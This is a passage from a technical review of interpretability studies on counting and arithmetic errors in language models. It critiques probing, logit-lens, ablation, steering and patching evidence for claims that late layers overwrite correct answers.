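They conclude that these components suppress the correct answer. But the gap can widen even while the correct answer gains probability. Suppose the correct answer is 2, but 1 scores one point higher at every layer. If the two digits share 10% of the probability, 1 has 7.3% and 2 has 2.7%, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. If the last layer makes the model more certain that a digit comes next, and the two now share 90%, 1 has 65.8% and 2 has 24.2%. The gap has grown to 41.6 percentage points, although the difference between the two digits' scores hasn't changed.

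Choosing only wrong answers also guarantees a positive gap at the end. The difference in scores between the two digits, which Datta and colleagues used in their patching experiments, would be a better measure. Measuring prompts whose correct answer is 1 would also help. If Qwen's final layer raises the score for 1 just as much on those prompts, it is adding a fixed preference for 1. That preference could still cause errors through overwriting, as *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports for a late MLP block in Llama 3.2.

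The researchers also found some causal evidence by patching states between prompts with different words or letters. No single attention head carried the letter information, and patching one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the result 10% to 15% worse. However, they kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer to the first prompt, so that head's effect on error cases remains unclear.

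### Counts that barely affect the digit scores

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that models miscount because they encode counts along directions the output layer barely responds to.

Each of the 4,320 prompts contained a short passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." The prompts combined six counts (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12) with different passage lengths, spacings and numbers of other animals. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and states with 4,096 dimensions. Garcia also tested Mistral 7B, Pythia 410M and Qwen3-14B.

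The probes were linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. Garcia measured their fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in counts that the predictions explain. In the main analysis, Garcia averaged the model's states over all the tokens that mention the counted animal. $R^2$ was 0.977 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.997 at layer 3. With shuffled labels, it was about zero.

The wide range of counts, from 1 to 12, inflates these $R^2$ values. An $R^2$ of 0.977 still leaves a typical error of about 0.6, which makes rounding to the nearest count unreliable, while 0.997 leaves an error of about 0.2. On easy prompts, where counts range from 1 to 3, the $R^2$ at layer 0 was only 0.664.

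Averaging the states can also do some of the counting. Suppose the state at each cat encodes its place in the sequence. For five cats, the places are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their average is 3. In general, $n$ cats give an average of $(n+1)/2$, so a linear probe can recover $n$ by doubling the average and subtracting 1. This would work even if the total never reached the end of the prompt. It would also make the strong fit at layer 0, before most of the processing, less surprising.

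Garcia acknowledges that the model never forms this averaged state, and reports a second test that probed the last token of the prompt. The fit there was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. On prompts with counts of 1 to 9, the rounded output of a probe at layer 2 was correct 96.0% of the time. This is better evidence than the result from the averaged state, because the output layer reads the state at the last token.

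The logit lens gave a very different result at the same position. It ranked the correct number above all other numbers on 41.6% of 500 prompts at layer 26, its best layer, and on only slightly fewer, 38.6%, at the final layer. The correct number ranked first at an average of 2.4 of the 36 layers on prompts that the model got wrong, compared with 15.5 on prompts that it got right. These results look more like a readout failure with a weak signal than overwriting, although overwriting may have occurred on some prompts where the correct number briefly ranked first. The answer to one prompt in six was 12, which Qwen writes as two tokens.

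### What a cosine near zero means

To explain the gap, Garcia compared each probe's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ with the weights $\mathbf{e}_k$ that the output layer uses to score the token for number $k$. These weights form one column of the unembedding matrix as written earlier, but Garcia uses the transposed matrix and calls them rows. The cosine measures how far two vectors point the same way:

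$$\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{e}_k) = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_k\rVert}$$

If the state moves a distance $t$ along the probe's direction, and one ignores the final normalisation, the score for number $k$ changes by

$$\Delta z_k = t\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_k\rVert \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{e}_k)$$

The digit rows in Qwen3-8B have an average length of 1.455. Moving the state by 10 units therefore changes a digit's score by 0.23 points if the cosine is 0.016, and by about 1.5 points if it is 0.1.

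The average absolute cosine was 0.016, and it was at most 0.032 at every layer. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so 0.032 is only two standard deviations from zero. In a permutation test, the count directions were no better aligned with the output rows than random directions ($p = 0.79$).

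Any direction might have a low cosine in so many dimensions, so Garcia also tested a probe for the token that the model was about to print. Its average cosine was 0.115, compared with 0.035 for the count probe in the same test. Information that the model does output can therefore have a higher cosine, though still a low one.

### Why low cosines don't locate the error

A probe's weights need not point in the direction the state moves as the count rises, because they also cancel out noise. In a toy example, the state is $(c + 10n, n)$, where $c$ is the count and $n$ is noise. A probe with weights $(1, -10)$ recovers $c$ exactly by subtracting ten times the second number from the first. A change in the count moves the state along $(1, 0)$, which has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the probe's weights. An output row pointing along $(1, 0)$ would therefore respond fully to the count despite its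 low cosine with the probe.

Garcia tried three other ways of finding a count direction in layers 31 to 35. The difference between average states, which does follow how the state changes with the count, gave an average cosine of 0.038, and the direction of greatest variation gave 0.040. Both are about three times the random baseline of 0.013, although Garcia describes all four results as near or below random.

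Low cosines also occur when the model counts well. On 540 more natural prompts about dogs, tools, books and other things, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, but the average cosine was 0.015. In another test, Garcia trained the digit rows on counting examples, which raised the cosine from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy from a baseline of 24.5% to 51.5%. The new cosine was still below 0.032, which the paper treats as nearly a right angle.

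Later layers can also re-encode a count before the output layer receives it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open models and found that probes could read the count at every depth, but that shifting the count changed the answer only when the shift was made in the middle layers. A separate set of directions for numerical output became active in late layers, at nearly the same depth whether the model was counting, copying a number or retrieving one. In a model that works this way, the count direction at layer 2 need not align with the output rows, so a low cosine between them would be normal. An error could arise later, when the model converts the count for output.

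### Repairing the output rows or the attention weights

Garcia then tried to repair Qwen3-8B in two places. The first repair retrained only the nine output rows for the digits 1 to 9, or 36,864 numbers. The second left the output layer unchanged and used LoRA to add small trainable corrections, totaling 7.67 million numbers, to the frozen attention weights in all 36 layers. The corrections applied to the query matrices, which help determine where a token attends, and the value matrices, which help determine what it copies.

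The first test limited the model's answer to the nine digits, and the second allowed any next token. In the third, the model generated text freely, and Garcia scored the first number in it.

| Method | Digits only | Any next token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention weights adapted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
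| Probe's count forced into the scores | 98.7% | – | 72.4% |

The 83.1% is an average over five runs that mixed counting things, counting letters and addition. Their results ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs on counting things alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

With the retrained rows, the model scored 0% in free generation because it did not print a digit. In one test, none of its answers contained a digit within the first eight tokens. When Garcia allowed only digits during generation, accuracy was 59.2%. So retraining the rows had made the model better at picking the right digit, but had not made it print digits in free generation.

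Another experiment separates these two problems. The digit rows in Qwen3-8B are shorter than most other rows, which puts digits at a disadvantage against other tokens. Tripling their length without changing their directions raised accuracy from 0% to 26.5% when the model could output any token. This nearly matched the 26.8% it scored when it could output only digits. The longer rows led the model to output digits but didn't help it choose the right one.

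The 60.3% in the table comes from rows that Garcia trained to outscore other tokens as well. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so given the same prompts, those rows would produce the right digit first about 60% of the time. The 0% must come from different rows or different prompts, so it doesn't show that every repair to the output rows fails in free generation.

The attention repair is more informative about where the fault lies. It left the output layer unchanged, yet the model then chose the right digit 96.0% of the time, so the original output rows can produce correct counts if earlier layers supply a suitable state. The repair did not rotate the early count direction towards those rows. At layer 2, the average cosine between them went from 0.0089 to 0.0070. At the final layer, the probe's fit rose from 0.974 to 0.998, and the logit lens's accuracy in identifying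 the correct number rose from 9.3% to 71.8%.

Low cosines show a mismatch between two parts of the model, but retraining either part can reduce it, so they don't by themselves place the fault in the output layer. Attention may instead fail to convert the count into the form that the output layer needs. The evidence fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the explanation that the output rows are wrong. Both repairs also used correct answers in training, so they show which changes are enough to improve counting, but not which part caused the original errors.

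Some information about the count may be lost before the final layer. If the counts 1 to 9 are equally common and the probe's errors are normally distributed, a fit of 0.974 gives the right number after rounding only about 77% of the time. The 98.7% in the table depends on a probe at layer 2, so comparing it with the 60.7% for retrained rows compares two different states. Garcia attributes much of this shortfall to competition from the rest of the vocabulary, but the 60.7% comes from a test limited to digits.

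In a separate test, a logistic classifier trained on final states reached 100%, while the model's own digit scores were right only 10% of the time. This is the paper's strongest evidence for a readout failure from comparing two readouts of the same state. But nine retrained rows of the output layer form nearly the same kind of classifier, so they should come close to 100% on the same prompts. The best version in a follow-up experiment reached only 67.5%, and the difference may be due to the classifier having had easier prompts.

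### Controls and baselines

Garcia also tested whether the repair depends on attention in particular, by adapting other weights in single runs:

| Weights adapted | Free generation | Rank of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 63.5% | 9 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLP | 96.0% | 3,384 |

Garcia argues that changing the query and value matrices fixes the route to the output layer, whereas changing the MLPs helps through general capacity. This interpretation relies on the correct digit's rank among all tokens at the final layer, but the version with a rank of 3,384 had the best accuracy. A model can rank the correct digit low because it is about to print another token first, and still give the right number afterward. The rank therefore doesn't show whether the output layer can read the count.

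This comparison may also have used a much smaller repair than the main runs. The paper reports 0.13 million trainable parameters for adapting the query matrices alone, which matches adapting one layer of Qwen3-8B, not all 36. That could explain why query and value adaptation reached only 63.5% here but at least 94.5% in the main runs on counting things.

Other controls are more convincing. Assigning the retrained rows to the wrong digits should give about 11% accuracy by chance. In a test on a different set of prompts, the correctly assigned rows reached 97.5%. Injecting a random direction into the scores instead of the probe's direction left accuracy at its baseline of 11.3%. Training the digit rows on arithmetic for 3,000 steps did not improve counting either, so the improvement required counting examples, not just more practice with digits.

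Retraining output rows doesn't improve every task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, retraining the rows for the answer letters lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. The probes were also much more closely aligned with these rows, with cosines of 0.31 to 0.48.

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, gave a different null result. On problems with single-digit answers, the probe's fit was about zero, and retraining the rows raised accuracy from 9.6% to 12.8%. Garcia takes this to mean that the model has not yet computed the answer at the end of the prompt, so a readout repair has nothing to recover. The result also shows that the probe could not solve these problems by itself, although solving a word problem is much harder than extracting a count. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, retraining the rows raised accuracy only from 20.0% to 28.0%.

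How badly Qwen3-8B failed before any repair depends heavily on how Garcia ran the test. Its accuracy in free generation on the synthetic counting prompts was 0.1%, 7.2%, 25.5% or 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and the number of tokens allowed, and Garcia warns against comparing these figures. The correct digit's rank among all tokens varies even more. It was between 9th and 93rd for different counts in one analysis, and its median was about 56,000th in another.

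Some apparent failures are also not mistakes in counting. With a chat format, only 22% of first tokens were the correct digit, because the model began with a marker that opens its reasoning, but 91% of its final answers were correct. Final-answer accuracy fell to 45.6% after Garcia replaced the digit rows with rows trained on synthetic prompts.

The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its conclusions often combine figures from different prompts. Its code is public, so other researchers can run the probe, the output layer and both repairs on the same set of error cases.

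## Changing late layers to test whether they cause the error

Garcia's repairs showed which changes to a model's weights are enough to improve its counting. Changing a block's output while the model runs instead tests whether that block, with its existing weights, helps produce the wrong answer. A probe can't show this because it doesn't change the model's calculation.

A changed answer is not enough to establish overwriting, however. Suppose a model should print 10 but prints 8, because a late block adds 4 points to the score for 8. The scores before that block could have been either of these (the numbers are invented):

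| Scores before the block | 8 | 10 | 12 | Printed with the block | Printed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the lead | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong answer in the lead | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

In both cases the block makes the model print 8, and removing it changes the answer. But the block replaced a right answer only in the first case. In the second, it replaced an answer that was already wrong because of an earlier error. Evidence of overwriting must therefore show that the right answer ranks first just before the block and that the model prints it when the block's contribution is removed.

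### Counting ten apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a space-separated list of ten. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Each "apple" is a single token, so the errors can't come from the way the tokeniser splits words.

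Venkatesh applied the logit lens three times in each late layer: before the layer, after its attention block, and after its MLP. In each of the three failing models, an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the network raised the wrong answer to the top of the number tokens:

| Model | Layer | Before the layer | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
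| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong number. The readings for Llama 1B do not support this, because the top-ranked number before the MLP was 12, not the correct count of 10. The 10 was among the top five tokens in the last layers but never ranked first. This matches the second row of the invented example, where one wrong answer replaces another.

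The 12 does not seem to be a count, because the readings were 12, 12 and 8 for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh tested. For the eight-word list, the MLP therefore replaced a wrong number with the right one.

Llama 3B's result is closer to overwriting, since the right answer, 10, led before layer 26. But 10 also led for lists of 11 and 12 words, so it may be a default that happens to be right for ten apples. In Qwen, the logit lens could not show the right answer, because Qwen writes 10 as two tokens and the readings cover only single tokens.

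### What happened without the MLP

Venkatesh then ablated these MLPs in the two Llama models. One method set the MLP's output to zero. The other, used only in Llama 3B, replaced it with its average output on lists of different words.

| Words in the list | Llama 1B, normal | Llama 1B, zeroed | Llama 3B, zeroed | Llama 3B, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
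| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama 1B, ablation never restored the right answer. For ten apples, the model still printed 8. For 12 and 15 words, ablation turned one wrong answer into another, and for eight words it turned a right answer into a wrong one. For the list of 12 words, the correct answer, 12, ranked first before the MLP. If the MLP had only overwritten a finished answer, removing it should have produced 12, but the model printed 16.

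Venkatesh acknowledges that ablation in this model redirects the failure without correcting it, but still calls the MLP a necessary component. The unchanged answers for 9, 10 and 11 words contradict that claim.

The evidence from Llama 3B is stronger. Both methods moved the scores towards the right answer at every length, so the MLP does push towards the wrong one. With the averaged output, the model was right for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words and one too high for 10 and 12. However, this model answers 11 on the standard list of ten different words, so the averaged output may itself favour 11. That would help explain why the model printed 11 for both 10 and 11 apples.

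Changing the format had a much clearer effect. When Venkatesh put commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the ten apples, Llama 3B answered 10. With spaces, the MLP at layer 26 widened the lead of 14 over 10 by 1.75 points. With the other separators, it narrowed that lead by 2.1 to 4.1 points. The same MLP can therefore strengthen or weaken the wrong answer depending on the state it receives, so part of the cause must lie in earlier layers.

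Rewording the question also showed that the number that leads at layer 26 is not always the one the model prints. For "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", the logit lens again showed 10 before layer 26, and the MLP again favoured 14, by 1.06 points, but this time the model answered correctly. For a version that began with "Tally", the lens showed 8 both before and after the MLP, yet the model printed 10.

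### A count or a position?

The second part of the claim is that the right count was present all along. To test this, Venkatesh trained linear probes on the state at the last token of 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. Venkatesh fitted each probe to 12 prompts and used it to predict the list length in the remaining one. In Llama 1B, the fit ($R^2$) was above 0.99 at every layer from the first onwards.

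In these prompts, each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. If the rest of the prompt has $k$ tokens, the last token is at position $k + n$ for a list of $n$ apples. A probe that recovered only the position would predict the count perfectly, even if the model did not count the apples.

Venkatesh treats the poor fit before the first layer, $-0.17$, as a sign that the count emerges during the model's computation. But $-0.17$ is exactly the fit one would expect from states that are the same for every prompt. A probe can then only predict the average $\bar{n}$ of the other 12 lengths, which makes each error $13/12$ times the distance between the true length and the overall average:

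$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{13}{12}\right)^2 \approx -0.17$$

The last token is the same in every prompt, and these models add position information inside their attention blocks, not in the token's initial vector. So a probe for position would also fail before the first layer and could succeed right after it.

The paper reports no control for position or prompt length, but it compares repeated words with lists of different words. In the middle and late layers of Llama 1B, the probe's average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words. Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count more precisely for repeated words, the condition where it fails. A simpler explanation is that prompts with repeated words differ only in length, while lists of different words also vary in content, which adds noise.

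Venkatesh already had prompts that could help separate the two explanations. In one condition, a banana replaced the fifth of the ten apples. A probe for the number of apples should return 9 on this list, while a probe for position should return 10. Adding filler before the list would also test this, because it changes the last token's position without changing the count.

The fit was also lower, at 0.95, in layer 26 of Llama 3B, the model with the best evidence of overwriting. For lengths of 3 to 15, that means a typical error of about 0.8. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding the prediction gives the right count less than half the time. The probe therefore can't reliably show that the state contained a 10 instead of a 9 or an 11.

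### One kind of error, two responses

Ait Hou and colleagues had far more data (520 lists for each of seven models), and their probes recovered the true length in at least 85% of the error cases.

They also checked how often the probe was right while the model was wrong against what chance would produce. If the two made their mistakes independently, the expected share of such lists would be

$$P(\text{probe right, model wrong}) = a_{\text{probe}}\,(1 - a_{\text{model}})$$

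For Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe's accuracy was 92.3% and the model's was 70.4%, so the expected share is 27.3%, and the actual share was 25.2%. The actual shares for the other six models were about as close to the expected ones. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that a large number of such cases isn't evidence of anything special in the state, and they rely instead on the probe's accuracy on error cases.

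Near-independence also leaves the cause of the errors open. It would be expected if the model formed the right count and lost it later, or if the probe detected something the model doesn't use in its answer, such as the length of the prompt. The common words are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, so list length and position rise together here too. Ait Hou and colleagues' methods include a transfer test to other kinds of list, but their account of the probe results gives no figure for it.

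They nearly controlled for position when they placed about 760 tokens of filler before the list and asked Qwen 32B for the count. The filler barely changed the model's accuracy, which fell from 100% to 90% on lists of five words and from 5% to zero on lists of 13. Running the probe on the same prompts would show whether it still returns the right count at a very different position.

Qwen 14B and Gemma 2 27B share Qwen 32B's tendency to give an even number for an odd list. Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether the same late change would correct all three. To find candidate layers in Qwen 32B, they measured how far each MLP's output $\mathbf{m}^l$ pushed towards the right digit and away from the wrong one:

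$$\mathbf{m}^l \cdot (\mathbf{w}_{\text{right}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{wrong}})$$

The $\mathbf{w}$ vectors are the output layer's weights for the two digits. The researchers then multiplied the output of one late MLP at a time by $-0.5$.

In a first test on eight of Qwen 32B's errors, changing the best layer corrected six. A similar test on Gemma 27B suggested that the method would correct about 69% of its errors. Choosing the best of many layers on eight examples greatly inflates such figures, so for the main test the researchers used all the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words. They chose the best layer on half of these errors and measured its success on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

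| Model | Errors tested | Corrected in the held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 102 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 103 | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 112 | 5.5% |

The estimate for Gemma fell from 69% to 5.5%, so the two families respond differently to this change despite making the same kind of error. Ait Hou and colleagues had also guessed that the method works only when a model's wrong answers cluster on a few numbers. They tested this on Mistral Small 24B, whose wrong answers are more spread out, and the method corrected 28% of its errors, a larger share than in either Qwen model.

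### A correction by reversal

Multiplying an output by $-0.5$ removes it and also adds half of it in reverse. Suppose the right digit is already one point behind before the MLP, which then puts it another three points behind. Removing the MLP's output would still leave the right digit one point behind. Multiplying that output by $-0.5$ instead adds 1.5 points, which puts the right digit half a point ahead. The model now prints the right digit, although that digit was behind even before the MLP. The correction rates for Qwen are therefore compatible with both rows of the first table.

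The layer results don't identify a single faulty MLP either. In Qwen 32B, the MLP that pushed most strongly towards the wrong digit was in layer 62 of 64, but the best layer for correcting the first eight errors was 52, and the layer chosen most often in the main test was 49.

The change also made some correct answers wrong. In Qwen, it fixed 84 errors but introduced 182 new ones. When the researchers varied the multiplier on one late MLP, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.5% on lists of even length but fell from 65.3% to 58.1% on lists of odd length. This looks more like a shift in a general preference for some numbers than the recovery of a hidden count. If the MLP had been suppressing correct answers, weakening it should have raised accuracy on both kinds of list.

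Steering moved the answers in all three models. For a list of true length $N$ that the model had counted as $\hat{y}$, the researchers added a multiple of the difference between the average states for those two lengths:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \beta\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_N - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\hat{y}})$$

At its best, this corrected about 33% of the errors in Qwen 32B, 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma. Like the steering by Štefánik and colleagues, it requires knowing the right answer. It also made many correct answers wrong. When the researchers took lists that Gemma had counted correctly and steered it away from the nearest of its common wrong answers, its accuracy on these lists fell from 100% to 35%.

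They also set the value that the probe reads from the state to the target count, which had no effect. If the target was the true length, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction. The probe already returned the true length in most of the error cases, so the change would have barely altered the state. A better test would be to set the value to a different number and check whether the answer changes to match.

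### Separate parts for the probe and the output

Another approach is to find and remove the parts of the model that produce the probe's signal. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* with Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the model Sun and colleagues used in their addition study. Their probes detected toxicity, positive sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truthfulness rather than numbers.

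They first approximated the MLPs' outputs as sums of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they then traced which features contributed most to the score of the next token, and which contributed most to the probe's score $\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{h}$. Some features appeared in both groups. The researchers ablated the features that mattered only to the probe, those that mattered only to the output, and those that mattered to both. In Gemma, the results on 50 prompts for each concept were:

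| Concept | Probe score, normal | Probe score without probe-only features | Outputs changed | Probe score without output-only features | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate mechanisms. The experiment does show that an intervention can change a probe's score a great deal without changing the next token. This complements amnesic probing, where removing decodable information from BERT sometimes did not hurt its performance.

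However, the separation partly results from how the researchers chose the features. A feature counts as probe-only if it has little estimated influence on the next token, so it is unsurprising that removing it seldom changes that token. The output-only groups contained about 300 to 540 features with a strong influence on the next token, and we would expect removing that many to change it. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing random groups of the same size.

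Some features belong to both groups, which makes the separation less clean. Removing these shared features cut the probe's score for truthfulness by 93% and changed 67% of the outputs. For toxicity, removing them lowered the probe's score slightly more than removing the probe-only features did, and changed 38% of the outputs. Truthfulness is also the only concept where removing the probe-only features affected the output, and it is the closest of the four concepts to answer correctness. In Llama 1B, removing the probe-only features changed no outputs for any concept, but the truthfulness probe there was only 55.2% accurate, so it had little to detect.

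The next token after a toxic quotation often need not depend on toxicity, but the answer to a sum has to depend on the sum. Tracing a probe for the correct digit in the same way would therefore be worthwhile, starting with sums that the model gets right. If removing the probe-only features did not change those answers, the model would not need the features to produce them, and finding the features in the error cases would not be evidence that a later layer had lost the answer.

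### Decodable failures that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a probe to correct a model's errors on medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each multiple-choice question ten times, with written reasoning. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the long wrong ones as overthinking. The linear probe's task was to distinguish overthinking from other failures, not to identify the right answer.

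The probe was 71.6% accurate, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. It identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. The signal is statistically reliable but weak.

Liu tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions, with different directions, layers and strengths. None reliably improved accuracy:

| Change during the run | Effect on accuracy, in points |
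|---|---|
| Direction matched to the type of failure | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers at once | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers at once | −1.6 |
| Direction common to all failures | −12.1 |
| Overthinking direction removed | −3.6 |
| Ten random directions removed, average | +0.3 |
| Small trained network added | +2.8 |

The steering did affect the model, since between 38% and 56% of its answers changed in the runs that Liu examined in detail. As a further check, Liu successfully used the same code to steer the model's refusals.

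A single test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small gain, so Liu relies on all 29 tests together. Liu calculates that if the true gain were 2.5 points or more, the chance that all 29 results would be near zero is less than one in $10^{15}$. That figure is too small because the tests were not independent. They used the same model, the same questions and many similar directions.

Liu's main explanation is that the direction for overthinking overlaps with directions the model needs for the task. About 88% of this direction was common to all wrong answers, and removing it harmed accuracy, while removing random directions did not. Liu also allows that the model may need the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly.

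The probe read the model's state at the end of the finished answer, after the model had already made its mistake. A probe of the state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, was only 54.4% accurate, against 50% by chance. Much of the decodable signal may therefore be a result of the mistake rather than a cause of it. Directions taken from the end of the question avoid this problem, but they also failed to produce a reliable gain.

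A fixed direction also can't indicate which option is right, since Liu added the same vector whether the right option was A or D. At best, it could improve the model's reasoning in general. Steering towards a known number, as in the counting and arithmetic studies, is an easier task. Liu's null result therefore does not show that the states lacked a right answer, or that steering could never restore one. The small trained network, which could change each state differently, corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right answers wrong.

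### When later layers compensate

A further problem with all ablation experiments is that the rest of the model reacts to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the score of the top token, with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced by its output on another prompt.

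One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also disrupts every later layer that depends on it. On most prompts and in most layers, it was smaller. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more than before. Several later MLPs that had been pushing against the top token also pushed less. With invented numbers, the contributions to that token's score might look like this:

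| Component | Normal run | Layer 18 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 18 | +3 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 20 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Late MLPs | −2 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | +1.5 |

The layer contributes three points directly, yet ablating it causes a drop of only half a point. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair. It was usually partial, and it occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

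Self-repair could explain the result in Llama 1B. Without the MLP in layer 14, the model still printed 8 for ten apples, although 12 had ranked highest just before that MLP, so some later layer must have raised 8 above 12. It may do this in every run or only when the MLP is missing. Applying the logit lens to the ablated run and comparing each later layer's contribution with that in the normal run would help to tell which. The same doubt applies to Štefánik and colleagues' layer deletions, because removing a layer changes the input to every layer after it.

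A late MLP that lowers the right answer's score is not necessarily at fault. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs lowered the top token's score even on prompts that the model could complete correctly. Datta and colleagues found late components that widened the gap between a wrong letter count and the right one, but they measured this only when the model answered wrongly. To show that such a component causes errors, one would need to find that it lowers the right answer's score more when the model is wrong than when it is right.

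### Patches that open an unused path

Patching part of a state can mislead in the opposite way, by making a direction look important when the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a toy network similar to this one. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, $\mathbf{h} = (c, d, p)$, where $c$ and $p$ always equal the count and $d$ is always zero. The model prints $p + 2d$, so $c$ has no effect on the answer.

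For five apples the state is $(5, 0, 5)$, and for seven it is $(7, 0, 7)$. Now patch the five-apple run along the direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, using the state $\mathbf{h}'$ from the seven-apple run:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}\,\big(\mathbf{v} \cdot (\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})\big) = (6, 1, 5)$$

The model prints $5 + 2 = 7$, as if the patch had changed its count from five to seven. But the patch did not change $p$, the only number that normally determines the answer. It moved half of the difference in $c$, which the model does not use, into $d$, which is constant in ordinary runs.

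Replacing both $c$ and $d$ with their values from the seven-apple run exposes the problem: the state becomes $(7, 0, 5)$, and the model prints 5. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching a larger part of the state that includes it does not, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction to produce its answer.

Makelov and colleagues reported similar effects in real language models, including one in factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would want to accept, and that the examples from real models result largely from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. They did not dispute the arithmetic of the toy case. Comparing a narrow patch with a larger one is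 a useful check whether or not "illusion" is the right term.

Steering along a probe's weights carries the same risk. Some of those weights may only cancel noise, so pushing the state along them can produce a combination of values that never occurs in an ordinary run.

### States the model never normally enters

In the toy example, no list of apples could produce the patched state $(6, 1, 5)$. Many of the interventions above also produce unusual states. When Ait Hou and colleagues steered a model from 12 to 11, they added 2, 4 or 8 times the difference between the average states for those lengths, so even the smallest change was twice the normal one. Reversing an MLP's output also gives later layers an input that the MLP might never produce. In Liu's experiments, a typical change was about 17% as long as the state. Liu also cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that steering takes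 a model into states that no prompt can produce.

McGrath and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing a layer's output with its real output on other prompts. Individual replacements had very different effects, so they averaged over 15 of them. But a realistic output can still conflict with the rest of the state, because it comes from a prompt about something else. The result can also depend on the choice of replacement. In Llama 3B, zeroing the MLP in layer 26 left the answer for ten apples at 14, while replacing its output with the average changed the answer to 11.

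Llama 3B's success with commas suggests a better replacement. One could save this MLP's output while the model correctly counts nine apples separated by commas, then insert it while the model processes ten apples separated by spaces. If the model then printed 10, the correct count must have reached the later layers without passing through this MLP, and the MLP's usual output must have been preventing the model from printing it. If the model printed 9, the inserted output would have supplied the answer, and the experiment would give no evidence that the model had counted to ten.

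## Errors in checking, retrieval and multi-step reasoning

In most of the studies so far, the model had to calculate a number. Models also make mistakes when they check a completed sum, repeat a value from earlier in the prompt, or build on an earlier step. Probes and patching suggest further causes for these errors, such as a result forming too late for the layers that need it or the model failing to connect a value to the question.

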